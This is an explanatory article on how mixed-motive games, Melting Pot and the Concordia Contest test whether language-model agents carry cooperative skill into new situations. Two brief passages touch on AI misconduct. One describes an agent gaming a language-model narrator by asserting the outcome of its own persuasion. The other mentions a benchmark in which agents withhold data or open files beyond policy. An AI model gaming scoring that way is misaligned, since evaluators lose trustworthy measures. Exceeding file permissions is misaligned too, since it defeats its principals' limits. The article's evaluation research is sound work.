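# Do language-model agents carry social skills into new mixed-motive situations? How games are used to test it

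## Mixed-motive games, language-model agents and what it means to generalise

A mixed-motive game is a situation in which the players gain from cooperating but their interests partly conflict. Two traders haggling both want a sale, but each wants a price that favours them. Workers deciding whether to strike all want the higher wage, but each would rather others lost the day's pay to get it. The word "game" comes from game theory, the mathematical study of such situations, where it means a set of players, the moves open to each, and a payoff, which is a number for how good an outcome is for a player.

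Researchers now place agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in mixed-motive games because companies have begun to let such agents negotiate, buy and settle disputes for people. An agent that bargains well in one game may bargain badly in the next. Its social skill generalises if it carries over to games and partners the agent has not met. Testing this requires some game theory, a clear idea of what the agent is, and care about what a score can establish.

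### Common and conflicting interests

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) arranges games along a line. One end is pure common interest, where anything that raises one player's payoff also raises the others'. *VS-Bench* (2025), a set of test games for AI agents, defines purely cooperative games more strictly, as those in which all players receive identical rewards. The other end is pure conflict, as in chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Mixed-motive games cover the wide range in between.

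That middle is very large. If two players have two moves each and rank the four possible outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the vast majority contain some common interest. Adding a third player usually gives at least one pair a chance to cooperate, even if only against the third. Dafoe and colleagues point out that AI research nonetheless became famous in large part for chess, Go and two-player poker, which offer no opportunity to cooperate.

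### Three games and their best replies

Three small games show why mixed-motive situations are hard. In each, one move counts as cooperating and the other as defecting. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the partner's.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two people might agree to swap goods by post, and each can send the goods or an empty parcel.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
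|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

| Stag Hunt | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag (cooperate) | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hunt hare (defect) | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other.

| Chicken | Partner swerves | Partner drives straight |
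|---|---|---|
| Swerve (cooperate) | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Drive straight (defect) | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

A best reply is the move that earns a player most, given what the partner does. Reading down the columns gives the following.

| Game | Best reply to a cooperating partner | Best reply to an uncooperative partner |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defect (5 rather than 3) | Defect (1 rather than 0) |
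| Stag Hunt | Cooperate (4 rather than 3) | Defect (3 rather than 0) |
| Chicken | Defect (5 rather than 3) | Cooperate (1 rather than 0) |

No fixed habit gives the best reply in all six cells. "Always cooperate" is right in only two. "Copy the partner" is always right in the Stag Hunt but always wrong in Chicken, where the best reply is the opposite of the partner's move. "Always defect" is right most often, in four cells, but it leaves a pair worse off than "always cooperate" does. Two players who always defect get 1 each in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 3 in the Stag Hunt and 0 in Chicken, whereas two who always cooperate get 3, 4 and 3.

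A player usually has to guess the partner's move, so the best choice can depend on what the player believes. Suppose a hunter thinks the partner will hunt stag with probability *p*. Hunting stag earns 4*p* on average and hunting hare earns 3 for certain, so stag is the better choice only if *p* is above 3/4. A hunter who gives even odds should hunt hare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) calls a Stag Hunt with this property a "stag hunt dilemma", in which both hunters prefer the stag but reasonable caution leads both away from it. In Chicken, by contrast, the more a driver expects the partner to swerve, the stronger the case for driving straight. If the partner swerves with probability *q*, driving straight earns 5*q* on average and swerving earns 3*q* + (1 − *q*), so driving straight is better once *q* exceeds 1/3. In the Prisoner's Dilemma,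 beliefs make no difference because defecting is best whatever the partner does.

All three games are versions of a social dilemma, a mixed-motive game in which each player is tempted to defect although all do better if all cooperate. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) define such a game by its payoffs. Mutual cooperation must pay more than mutual defection, more than cooperating with a defector, and more than the average of exploiting and being exploited. There must also be greed (exploiting a cooperator pays more than cooperating with one) or fear (defecting against a defector pays more than cooperating with one). Greed drives defection in Chicken, fear drives it in the Stag Hunt, and the Prisoner's Dilemma has both. The Chicken table above is a borderline case, because taking turns at 5 and 1 averages exactly the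 3 that mutual swerving pays.

### Repeated play, and why scores depend on partners

The games described so far are played once. When the same players repeat a game, they can respond to each other's earlier moves. Reciprocity means returning cooperation for cooperation and defection for defection. Its simplest form is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move.

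In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the best reply to any opponent, but when the game repeats, cooperating can be the best reply to tit-for-tat. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability *p*. Against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation earns 3 every round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − *p*). Constant defection earns 5 once and 1 in each later round, for 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for 5/(1 − *p*²). No other plan does better than the best of these three. Steady cooperation beats constant defection when *p* is above 1/2 and beats alternation when *p* is above 2/3, so above 2/3 it is the best reply. This result doesn't hold if both players know which round is last, because they then have reason to defect in that round, therefore in the one before it, and so on back to the first.

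Tit-for-tat is not always the best way to play. In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a tournament of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Tit-for-tat won, and won again against 63 entrants who had all seen the first results. In a close replication two decades later, it came fourteenth of fifty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that no strategy scores highest against every set of opponents. Constant defection is best against players who ignore the past, while constant cooperation is best against players who cooperate until the first defection and then never again. If two tit-for-tat players each have some small chance of making the wrong move, one mistake sets off a long run of retaliation. Over a long game their average score falls from 3 to 2.25, the same as if both had chosen their moves by tossing coins.

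A score in a mixed-motive game depends on both the player and the partners it met. An agent can earn 2.8 a round among reciprocators and 0.9 among defectors without any change in its skill.

### What a language-model agent is

A language model takes in text and produces text. To play a game it needs surrounding code that gives it the current situation, keeps a record of earlier rounds and turns its output into a move. That code is the scaffold, and an LLM agent is the model and scaffold together. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the scaffold a "harness" and defines an agentic language model as model plus harness.

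In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) write an agent's policy as π = LLM(*f*(*o*)), where *o* is what the agent observes and *f* is the scaffold that processes it. The policy π is the rule that maps observations to actions. In a haggling game, *o* might be a line of text with the seller's latest offer. The scaffold could add earlier offers from memory, compute the profit at each possible price, and ask the model what the seller seems to want before asking for a reply.

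A game score reflects this combination. A model that seems bad at bargaining may only have lacked a record of the previous offers. Partly for this reason, the 2024 Concordia Contest, which Smith and colleagues describe, gave every team the same model, so that no team could score higher by having a stronger one.

### What counts as new

The standard way to test generalisation in machine learning is to use examples held back from training. For example, developers train a program to recognise animals on one set of photographs and test it on another. A program that had memorised the first set would score perfectly on it but fail on the second. Game tests use the same method. Designers develop an agent on some scenarios, and testers then run it on held-out scenarios, which the designers could not see or tune on. The test is zero-shot if the agent gets no practice or worked examples in the new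 situation.

The analogy is looser than it appears, because an LLM agent is developed in two stages. The model first learns from an enormous body of text, and designers later tune the scaffold on certain scenarios. A Google Scholar search for "prisoner's dilemma" in 2025 returned 62,000 results. A scenario can therefore be new to the designers even though its payoff structure is among the best documented in social science. Researchers who report results on new games should specify whether the games were new to the designers, the model or both.

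It should also state in what respect, since a situation can change along several axes.

- **New rules.** The moves, payoffs or order of events differ. Small differences can matter even when the payoff tables agree. Leibo and colleagues studied an apple-gathering game and a pack-hunting game that both reduce to a Prisoner's Dilemma, and found a factor that promotes cooperation in one and discourages it in the other.
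- **New partners.** The rules stay and the other players change. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) replaced one strategy with another in the middle of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The language models recognised the switch but adapted more slowly than human players.
- **New wording.** Payoffs and partners stay and the framing changes, meaning the story in which the game is told. Chicken between drivers can become Chicken between two firms eyeing the same small market, with every best reply intact.
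- **New model version.** The scaffold stays and the developer replaces the model inside it. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation differs between generations of models as well as between developers, so last year's result may describe an agent that no longer exists.

Success along one axis is weak evidence of success along the others. An agent could work out unfamiliar rules perfectly and still trust every partner equally. Testers who change the rules and the partners at once cannot tell which change caused a failure. The Contest's designers therefore describe a game's rules (the substrate) separately from its other players (the background population).

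### Three claims that need different evidence

"Language-model agents do not generalise" can mean at least three things: that agents score low on new games, that they perform worse on held-out scenarios than on comparable familiar ones (a generalisation gap), or that they behave inconsistently from game to game.

Testers can show that an agent scores low using only its results on held-out games and a yardstick, such as the highest and lowest scores the game allows or the score of a simple reference player. Because this comparison does not include familiar games, it cannot show whether the agent's score dropped on new ones. Suppose one agent scores 0.42 out of 1 on familiar games and 0.40 on new ones, so it plays poorly but generalises almost perfectly. Another agent scores 0.90 on familiar games and 0.65 on new ones. It plays the new games much better than the first agent, but its score drops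 by 0.25.

To show a gap, a study needs to score the same agent in the same way on both sets of games and give grounds for thinking the sets are equally hard. One check is to run a reference player that nobody tuned on either set. If its score also falls, say from 0.80 to 0.60, then most of the second agent's drop probably reflects harder games or less helpful partners. Published evidence often doesn't meet this standard. Smith and colleagues measured low scores on held-out scenarios, but their evidence for a drop is that several participants reported markedly higher scores during development.

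Inconsistency is the easiest of the three to allege and to misjudge. A player who cooperates with a stag hunter in Stag Hunt and defects against a swerving driver in Chicken makes the best reply both times. Competent play should therefore produce cooperation rates that vary across games, whereas a player who always defects is perfectly consistent. To show a fault, testers have to hold the payoffs, the partner and the available information fixed while changing something that ought not to matter, such as the names of the moves. They also have to repeat the game often enough to rule out chance, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs.

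### Skill and disposition

An agent may fail to cooperate because it lacks the skill or because it is not disposed to. Dafoe and colleagues list the relevant skills as understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments and building institutions such as norms. A disposition is what an agent tends to do when it could do otherwise. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives vengefulness and a bias towards zero-sum thinking (treating every gain to the other side as a loss to oneself) as examples of dispositions that lead to conflict.

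Capabilities and propensities also relate to success differently. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models a capability with a rising S-shaped curve. It gives the probability of success as σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where θ is the agent's ability, *b* the difficulty of the task, *a* the steepness of the curve, and σ a function that climbs from 0 to 1, so more ability never lowers the chance of success. For a propensity, the paper's word for a tendency, θ is the strength of the tendency, and the model multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, so success is likely only while θ lies between a lower and an upper limit. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) applies the same idea to office work, where an agent can go wrong by withholding data that colleagues need or by opening files beyond what policy allows. The useful range also differs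 between the three payoff tables. A readiness to trust that wins the stag earns 0 against a defector in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma.

An agent's score reflects both its skill and its disposition, and separating the two takes an experiment. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) did this by having software play one side of an information exchange in which agents lost nothing by helping. OpenAI's o3 model reached 94.9% of the best possible output when software answered its requests, and 15.2% when software made the requests and o3 had to answer them.

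Researchers disagree about how well a disposition measured in one setting predicts behaviour in another. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that tendencies estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. But they had deliberately pushed the models towards one pole or the other, and the tendencies they tested, such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, did not include cooperativeness. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, studied cooperation directly and were less optimistic. They found that changing the framing of a task or the suggested role could change current models' behaviour dramatically, so they expect any one set of results to be a poor predictor of behaviour in new settings.

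They add that different motives can produce the same record of cooperation. One agent may help a copy of itself because it values the group's success for its own sake, while another may help because the copy happens to share its goals. The two agents behave identically as long as each one's interests agree with its copy's. If the copy's reward is changed to oppose the agent's own, the first agent should keep helping and the second should stop.

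## How a test separates new rules from new partners

The practice of describing a game's rules separately from its players comes from Melting Pot, a set of test games that the AI company DeepMind released in 2021. Its agents were programs trained by reinforcement learning, not language models. They tried actions, received numerical rewards and gradually favoured the actions that earned more. Researchers later applied the test design to language-model agents with few changes.

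### Melting Pot

Researchers usually train such agents in groups, and agents that learn together can adjust to one another so closely that they do well only with each other. In Clean Up, one of Melting Pot's games, players earn rewards by harvesting berries, but the berries stop growing if a river gets too dirty, and cleaning it takes time away from harvesting. A group might learn to have the same two players always clean. That group would score very well, but one of its harvesters might never clean if it joined players who take turns. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the reason for always measuring generalisation. Otherwise, researchers can mistake agents' increasing adjustment to one another for progress.

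Such testing needs many unfamiliar situations, and building each one can take as much work as designing a computer game. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, reduced this work by swapping the players. Every player is part of every other player's situation, so a swap produces a new test even if the game stays the same. They summed up the design as "Substrate + Background Population = Scenario". The substrate is everything except the players: the map, the objects on it and the rules for how things move. The background population is a group of agents trained to serve only as test partners. The first release had over 80 scenarios. The second had over 250, on more than 50 substrates, and allowed players in the same game to have different roles, with different actions and information.

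Agents can practise on a substrate for as long as their designers like, but they never meet the background population before the test. The rules are therefore familiar and only the partners are new. In resident mode the agents being tested, called focal agents, outnumber the background players, and in visitor mode they are the minority. Leibo and colleagues explain why both modes matter with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company cannot know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, so they have to drive safely in either case.

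Melting Pot also has a universalisation mode, which fills every place with copies of one agent to show what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent. This helps diagnose failures, because if an agent cannot keep the river clean even among its own copies, unfamiliar partners are not the main problem. The mode doesn't test generalisation, since it includes no strangers.

The score for a scenario is the average total reward of the focal players. If five focal players earn 40, 30, 30, 20 and 30, the score is 30, whatever the background players earn. Leibo and colleagues suggest measuring the background players' rewards separately, to detect focal agents that do well by making other players do worse. They also found that agents trained to maximise the whole group's reward often coped less well with new situations than agents trained to maximise their own, a difference that training scores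 alone would not have shown.

None of the original games involved conversation. Leibo and colleagues said communication and language was the largest area of research they had left out.

### The language-agent version in symbols

Smith and colleagues adapted the design to language-model agents for the 2024 Concordia Contest. They start from a definition of intelligence by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter: the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Smith and colleagues add that cooperative intelligence also requires achieving goals with a wide range of co-players, and their notation represents environments and co-players separately.

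They write a substrate as *E* = (*S*, *O*, *A*, *p*). In a game about a strike, the symbols would mean the following.

- *S* is the set of states the world can be in. One state might be "day two, four workers on strike, no offer from the boss".
- *O* is the set of joint observations, with one observation for each player. A worker might see how many people struck yesterday but not how much money the boss has left.
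- *A* is the set of joint actions, with one action for each player, such as five workers striking while the sixth goes to work.
- *p* takes the current state and everyone's actions, and gives the probability of each possible next state and of what each player will observe.

This is called a partially observable stochastic game without rewards. It is partially observable because players see only part of the state, and stochastic because *p* gives probabilities. Unlike Melting Pot's substrates, which include a reward for each player, *E* contains only the rules and dynamics, and the score is added separately.

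A scenario is *G* = (*E*, ρ, mode), where ρ is the background players' strategy and the mode is either resident or visitor. The score of a focal agent that follows the policy π is a single number, *s*(*G*, π).

To test new partners, a tester changes ρ and keeps *E* and the mode fixed. To test new rules, the tester changes *E* and keeps ρ and the mode fixed. Suppose tests with a reference player have confirmed that the four conditions are equally hard, and an agent gets these scores out of 1.

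| | Familiar partners | New partners |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar rules | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| New rules | 0.75 | 0.40 |

This agent's score fell by 0.05 with new rules alone and by 0.20 with new partners alone. With both, it fell by 0.40, which is 0.15 more than the sum of the two separate drops. Perhaps the agent can work out a new partner's intentions only when it already understands the game.

Melting Pot cannot fill in the bottom row because its policies do not transfer between substrates, whose observations and actions can differ. In the language version, all observations and actions are English text, so one agent can haggle in one scenario and go on strike in another. Background players can also move between games, but a partner with the same description may have a very different effect. For example, a partner whose stubbornness holds a strike together may ruin a sale when playing the seller.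 Keeping ρ nominally fixed therefore doesn't guarantee that the partners are equally helpful.

### What each mode tests

Smith and colleagues want an agent's pattern of cooperation to resist uncooperative strategies, remain stable whenever possible, and change only to a better pattern. The idea comes from evolutionary game theory, where researchers ask whether a strategy common in a population can survive the arrival of a rare mutant. The mutants are the background players in resident mode and the focal agent in visitor mode.

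| Mode | Background players | What the scenario tests |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | Uncooperative | Whether cooperation among the focal copies resists defectors |
| Resident | Cooperative | Whether that cooperation stays stable |
| Visitor | Cooperative | Whether the focal agent adopts the others' way of cooperating |

For example, suppose six workers can each work or strike on any given day. A worker earns 1 for a day's work and loses that pay by striking. If at least four strike on the same day, the boss gives all six workers a bonus worth 2 for that day.

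| | At least four strike | Fewer than four strike |
|---|---|---|
| A worker who strikes earns | 2 | 0 |
| A worker who goes to work earns | 3 | 1 |

Each worker earns 2 if everyone strikes and 1 if nobody does. Yet on any given day a worker earns more by going to work, unless exactly three of the other five are striking, in which case the worker's own choice decides whether the strike succeeds.

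In resident mode, five copies of the focal agent might share the workplace with one background player who never strikes. If all five copies strike, they earn 2 each and the background player earns 3. If the agent imitates whoever earned most, all five copies will go to work the next day and everyone's earnings will fall to 1. If it tolerates one free-rider, the copies will keep earning 2 each. The sixth worker might instead be cooperative but unfamiliar, perhaps one who strikes every day while arguing loudly about tactics. The scenario then tests whether the copies keep cooperating when that worker is present.

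In visitor mode, one focal agent joins five background workers who all strike. They may have a custom new to the agent, such as striking only on days when they have voted for it by a show of hands. The agent has to notice the custom and follow it, even if its own plan of striking every day until the boss gives in would also count as cooperative.

This visitor scenario tests only part of the requirement to change for the better. An agent that always copies the majority would pass, but it would also pick up a majority's bad habits. To detect such an agent, testers need visitor scenarios in which most background players behave worse than the focal agent.

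### Counting cooperators or adding up earnings

In the formal protocol, the score depends on the proportion of all players, focal and background, who play cooperative strategies. The designers of a scenario sort the possible strategies into cooperative and uncooperative ones in advance. Smith and colleagues borrow this simplification from the economist Thomas Schelling, who analysed complicated social situations as choices between two options. Counting the players who cooperate avoids the old economic problem of finding a common scale for adding one person's welfare to another's.

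A raw proportion of 5/6 can result from full cooperation in one mode and free-riding in the other. In the resident strike, if the strike-breaker always goes to work, 5/6 is the best possible score, which the focal copies get when all five of them strike. In the visitor strike, if the five background strikers always strike, 5/6 is the worst possible score, which the focal agent gets by going to work alone. Testers can correct for this by rescaling each scenario between its lowest and highest possible scores.

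The Contest scored agents on what each earned for itself (its individual returns), not on whether it cooperated. In the organisers' announcement, *Concordia Contest 2024* (2024), the Cooperative AI Foundation defined cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, and said that average returns would decide the ranking. Returns measure only whether an agent achieved its own goals, so they also measure cooperation only if cooperating earns the agent more in that scenario.

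Smith and colleagues call a scenario "cooperation-eliciting" when the focal agent does well if and only if it takes the opportunities for mutual gain. The strike is not cooperation-eliciting when it lasts a single day, because a visitor who goes to work while the other five strike earns 3, the highest payoff in the game, and produces the lowest count of cooperators.

Repetition and responsive partners can fix this. Suppose the strike runs for five days, and the background workers strike until somebody goes to work, then go to work every day after that. A visitor who strikes every day earns 2 × 5 = 10. One who goes to work every day earns 3 on the first day and 1 on each of the other four, for a total of 7. A visitor who knows when the game ends can still earn more by striking for four days and going to work on the fifth, for 8 + 3 = 11. The designers could prevent this by keeping the last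 day secret. Smith and colleagues report that agents in the Contest's games had short-term incentives to defect, but that defecting typically reduced both social welfare and the agent's own performance.

The two scores can also diverge when everyone cooperates. Suppose a seller paid 1 coin for a melon that is worth 3 coins to the buyer. Any price between 1 and 3 leaves both better off. If cooperating means reaching a deal, the count of cooperators is the same at a price of 1.10 as at 2.90, but the seller's return rises from 0.10 to 1.90. Counting cooperators therefore cannot distinguish a good bargainer from one who accepts anything, while scoring by returns puts a seller who leaves the buyer with almost nothing at the top. Reporting both scores, together with the partner's return, would take little extra work and would show which kind of success an agent had.

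### Uncooperative partners and the veil of ignorance

During the Contest's development phase, all the background players were inclined to cooperate. For the final evaluation, the designers added some uncooperative populations to check whether agents could adapt when partners offered no opportunity to cooperate. An agent that had learned to trust everyone could have done well throughout development and then lost heavily in the evaluation. The participants had some warning, since the organisers told them to build agents that find cooperative strategies while keeping irrational losses small.

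Counting cooperators is the wrong way to score these scenarios. If one focal agent is grouped with five others who will never strike, it earns 0 by striking and 1 by going to work, yet striking raises the proportion of cooperators from 0 to 1/6. Under scoring by individual return, an agent does better if it recognises that the strike will fail and goes to work.

Smith and colleagues describe the participants as working behind a "veil of ignorance". The phrase comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for a society if they did not know their own place in it. Participants had to build one agent without knowing which situation it would enter, whom it would meet or which character it would play. The organisers gave each copy of the agent a character with its own memories, personality and social position, and kept these details from the participants.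 During development, teams could submit an agent once every 24 hours and receive a score on public scenarios. The organisers withheld the scenarios that decided the final ranking.

The Contest did not hide everything from participants, who could practise on all five substrates. For the evaluation, the organisers varied the time and place of each story and the number of players, and brought in new background players. An agent might have practised on one strike and then faced another in a different town with a different workforce. This tests generalisation to new partners and settings within familiar types of game, but it gives little evidence of how an agent would handle a type of game that the agent's designers had never seen. Because setting, group size and partners all changed together, a fall in scores also cannot be divided among them in the way the two-by-two table allows.

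### One turn in Concordia

The Contest ran on Concordia, an open-source software library. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) takes Concordia's central idea from tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons and Dragons. In those games, players announce what they are trying to do, and a person called the game master tells them what happens. Concordia's game master is a program that uses a language model to do this job.

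In one of the Contest's haggling games, a submitted agent played Maeve, a merchant selling bruised apples to a woman named Linnea. A turn in such a game goes roughly as follows.

1. The game master sends Maeve's agent an observation in English, for example that Linnea has offered one coin per apple.
2. The agent stores the observation in its long-term memory, which is a collection of short texts.
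3. Modules in the scaffold, which Concordia calls components, search this memory and put questions to the language model. A common set of questions is what kind of situation this is, what kind of person Maeve is, and what such a person would do here. The answers form the agent's working memory.
4. The language model reads the working memory and writes an action in free text. Maeve replied that one coin was a bit low and suggested one and a quarter.
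5. The game master compares the attempted action with its own record of the world and writes an event statement, which settles what happened.
6. The game master updates its records and sends each player a new observation. A player who would not have noticed the event receives nothing.

Vezhnevets and colleagues write the action step as *a* ~ *p*(· | *f*(*z*)), where *z* is the working memory, *f* arranges it into a prompt, and *p* is the language model (not the substrate's *p*). The ~ means that the action *a* is a random draw from the model's possible outputs. The event statement *e* comes from a similar draw, *e* ~ *p*(· | *f*(*z*), *a*), where *z* is the game master's working memory and *a* is the action the player attempted. Because both steps are random, the same offer can lead to different events when testers rerun the game.

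Grounded variables in Concordia are facts that need to be tracked more strictly than a story can track them. Money is the usual example. The game master tracks how much each player has and can refuse an action that breaks the limits, such as a buyer with two coins trying to pay five. Designers choose the grounded variables for each game, so in a simulated election the game master would track votes.

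The last step is to calculate the payoffs. In each game, the Contest used a reward model, itself based on a language model, to turn the outcomes that the game master had produced into numbers. This can be delicate, as in Maeve's sale. She told Linnea that she had paid two coins for each apple. If so, selling at 1.25 coins would lose her 0.75 per apple, but if she was bluffing and had really paid half a coin, she would gain 0.75. The reward model has to use the cost in the game's records rather than the one Maeve claimed, although it receives both as text.

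### The five substrates

Smith and colleagues built the Contest's scenarios from five substrates.

| Substrate | Situation | Source of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants play a series of small games, talking before each choice | The small games are the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt |
| Pub Coordination | Friends choose which pub to visit, and a pub may turn out to be closed | Each has a favourite, but all want company |
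| Haggling | Two to four merchants in a town called Fruitville bargain over fruit in several rounds | Both sides want a deal, at different prices |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide each day whether to strike, with an organiser and a boss among the characters | Those who keep working earn wages while others strike |
| State Formation | The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders | Each must also satisfy influential people at home and keep its promises |

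The scenarios pose different strategic problems. In Reality Show, an agent has to recognise from the description which small game it is playing, because the best reply to the same partner in Chicken is the opposite of the best reply in the Stag Hunt. In State Formation, an elder has to balance concessions abroad against support at home, because one who concedes too much may lose that support and then be unable to deliver what they promised in the treaty.

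Pub Coordination differs from the other four games. Smith and colleagues describe all five as structurally similar to social dilemmas, but say that this one contains no explicit conflict, only a tension between meeting up and following one's own taste. Suppose two friends each get 2 points for meeting at their own favourite pub, 1 for meeting at the other's, and 0 for drinking alone. Once they have met, neither can gain by leaving, so neither faces the temptation to defect that defines a social dilemma. They may still struggle to agree where to go, especially if only one of them has heard that a pub has closed. An agent that does well in this game therefore shows skill at coordinating and sharing information rather than at resisting temptation.

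### What Concordia's second version changed

The Contest ran on version 1.8.9 of Concordia. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes version 2, which reorganises the library along the lines of the software used to make video games. The players and the game master were already built from components, but the new version makes them the same kind of object, a named container whose behaviour depends entirely on its components. Designers can start from ready-made combinations called prefabs. A tester who suspects that an agent negotiates badly because it plans badly can replace only the planning component and run the game again.

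Version 2 also lets designers choose whether players act simultaneously, in sequence or whenever they like, as people do on social media. This choice can change a game even when the payoffs stay the same. In the Stag Hunt, a hunter who moves at the same time as the partner has to guess the partner's choice, but one who moves second and has seen the partner choose the stag doesn't. Laboratories that run the same game with different timing may be testing different skills, so a description of a substrate has to include the order of moves.

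Vezhnevets and colleagues distinguish between using such simulations to compare AI systems, to tell good stories and to model real societies. They warn that one scenario cannot serve all three purposes equally well. A game master who bends the rules for a better plot helps a storyteller but undermines a comparison of AI systems, because comparisons need standard scenarios, clear measures of success and controlled variation.

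Building a scenario still takes considerable work. United Nations University counts 1,100 to 1,300 lines of code in standard Concordia examples with two to four agents, and up to 1,600 in examples with custom game masters and payoff logic. Its researchers built a web tool that replaces the programming with forms, and *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026) announced the release of the tool's code. The tool should make new games easier to write. Melting Pot avoided that work by changing only the players.

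### When the narrator makes mistakes

A language model that narrates a game can get the story wrong. In *Doing Things with Words*, Lombardi and Lenci (2025) used Concordia to run 200 short scenes between two characters. In one, a character asks "Can you open the window?" when the handle is broken, and the researchers varied which of the two knew about the handle. After each character acted, the game master wrote an event statement and then described any effect on the characters. The researchers had the model rate how well these effects fitted the scene from 1 to 5, and the average rating was 2.11 in the best case.

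The researchers traced some of the problems to the event statement, which the game master writes by condensing the full text of a scene. In one scene, the full text included a character's belief about whether someone had noticed his sister. The game master left this out of the statement and then worked from the shortened version.

Lombardi and Lenci tested only GPT-4o-mini, which is far behind current models, on scenes designed to depend on false beliefs, so the 2.11 is not an error rate for mixed-motive games. The same model produced the effects and rated them, with two people checking the ratings. A stronger narrator should make fewer mistakes, but condensing would still be a problem because later rulings in Concordia depend on earlier event statements, so a fact omitted once may stay out. Even rare errors add up in a long game. If a game takes 20 turns with four model outputs per turn,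 and each output independently has a 99% chance of being correct, only about 45% of games will be free of errors (0.99 to the power of 80).

Random mistakes by the narrator affect all agents alike, and testers can average them out by running more games, but more games will not correct mistakes that favour a certain style. A narrator might be too ready to accept confident writing. An agent that writes "I persuade the boss, who agrees to the raise" has described an outcome along with its attempt, and a careless narrator could let both stand. The agent would then score well at persuasion without having persuaded the other player. Changes to the model behind a test can also move the scores. Smith and colleagues report that participants in the Contest complained that changes to the evaluation model partway through had upset the baselines they used to measure their progress.

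Games with fixed rules do not have this weakness. In Melting Pot, a formula computes every reward from the state of the game and the players' actions, so anyone can rerun the calculation, and persuasive wording can't change the result. But players can do only what the programmers foresaw. In a narrated game about a strike, a worker can propose a hardship fund for strikers or offer the boss a shorter dispute in return for a smaller raise. In a game with only two buttons, "strike" and "work", the worker can do neither, and finding such ideas is a large part of what makes people good at cooperating.

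Designers can combine the two approaches. Vezhnevets and colleagues note that a Concordia game can let the language model make up everything that happens, restrict it with hard-coded limits, or do anything in between. In a strike game, the workers could argue in free text and then each choose "strike" or "work", after which code would count the strikers and pay the wages. Testers could then check every payoff by hand and still observe persuasion, promises and threats. However, the hardship fund would not be possible unless someone had written code for it.

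## What the Concordia Contest found

The Concordia Contest ran from September to December 2024 as part of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The Center for Brains, Minds and Machines at MIT announced it as a test of "zero-shot generalization to new social situations" (*The Concordia Contest at NeurIPS 2024*, CBMM, 2024). In their account of the results, Smith and colleagues report "significant gaps" between what the agents could do and what reliable cooperation would require. The agents scored low on held-out scenarios, but the data provide much less evidence about whether the same agents had done better on familiar ones. All the data come from tests with one small model.

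### One model and 25 scaffolds

The contest attracted 197 participants, who made 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams entered a final agent. Each team submitted only a scaffold, and the organisers supplied the model, Gemma 2 9B, which Google released in 2024. It has 9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was small even by that year's standards. The rules limited how often an agent could call the model at each step and how much text it could send and receive. They also barred agents from using outside tools or databases during the evaluation.

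Smith and colleagues had every team use Gemma 2 so that none could gain by using a stronger model. This also let teams without large budgets compete, and Gemma 2 gave the best performance for its price among the models the organisers considered, which included Llama and Mistral models. The scientific reason for using one model is that any difference between two agents' scores must then come from their scaffolds or from chance. This makes the contest a reasonable comparison of scaffolds, but it cannot show how any of them would perform with a better model.

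After the development phase, the organisers ran the final agents on 14 held-out scenarios. The five leading entries and one of the organisers' own agents then played a final round of cross-play, which means matches between separately built agents. Each agent was partnered with unfamiliar agents that were also trying to win. The agent that led after the held-out scenarios did not win the final round.

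### How the agents worked

The teams had very different ideas about what a cooperative agent needs. Suppose each team's agent plays Maeve, who is selling apples, and Linnea has just offered her one coin per apple.

Taehun Cha's winning agent looked for common ground among the players while considering its own expected profit. For example, it might note that both women want a sale and then check which prices would leave Maeve with a profit.

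Hyeonggeun Yun's agent came third. It used loss aversion, the idea from behavioural economics that people mind losing a sum of money more than they enjoy gaining the same sum. The agent gave each action a loss score from 0 to 10 and chose the one with the lowest expected loss. If accepting Linnea's offer scored 6, walking away scored 8 and asking for one and a quarter scored 3, it would make the counter-offer. The same rule could work badly in a strike, where a striker is certain to lose the day's pay but gets the bonus only if enough others strike.

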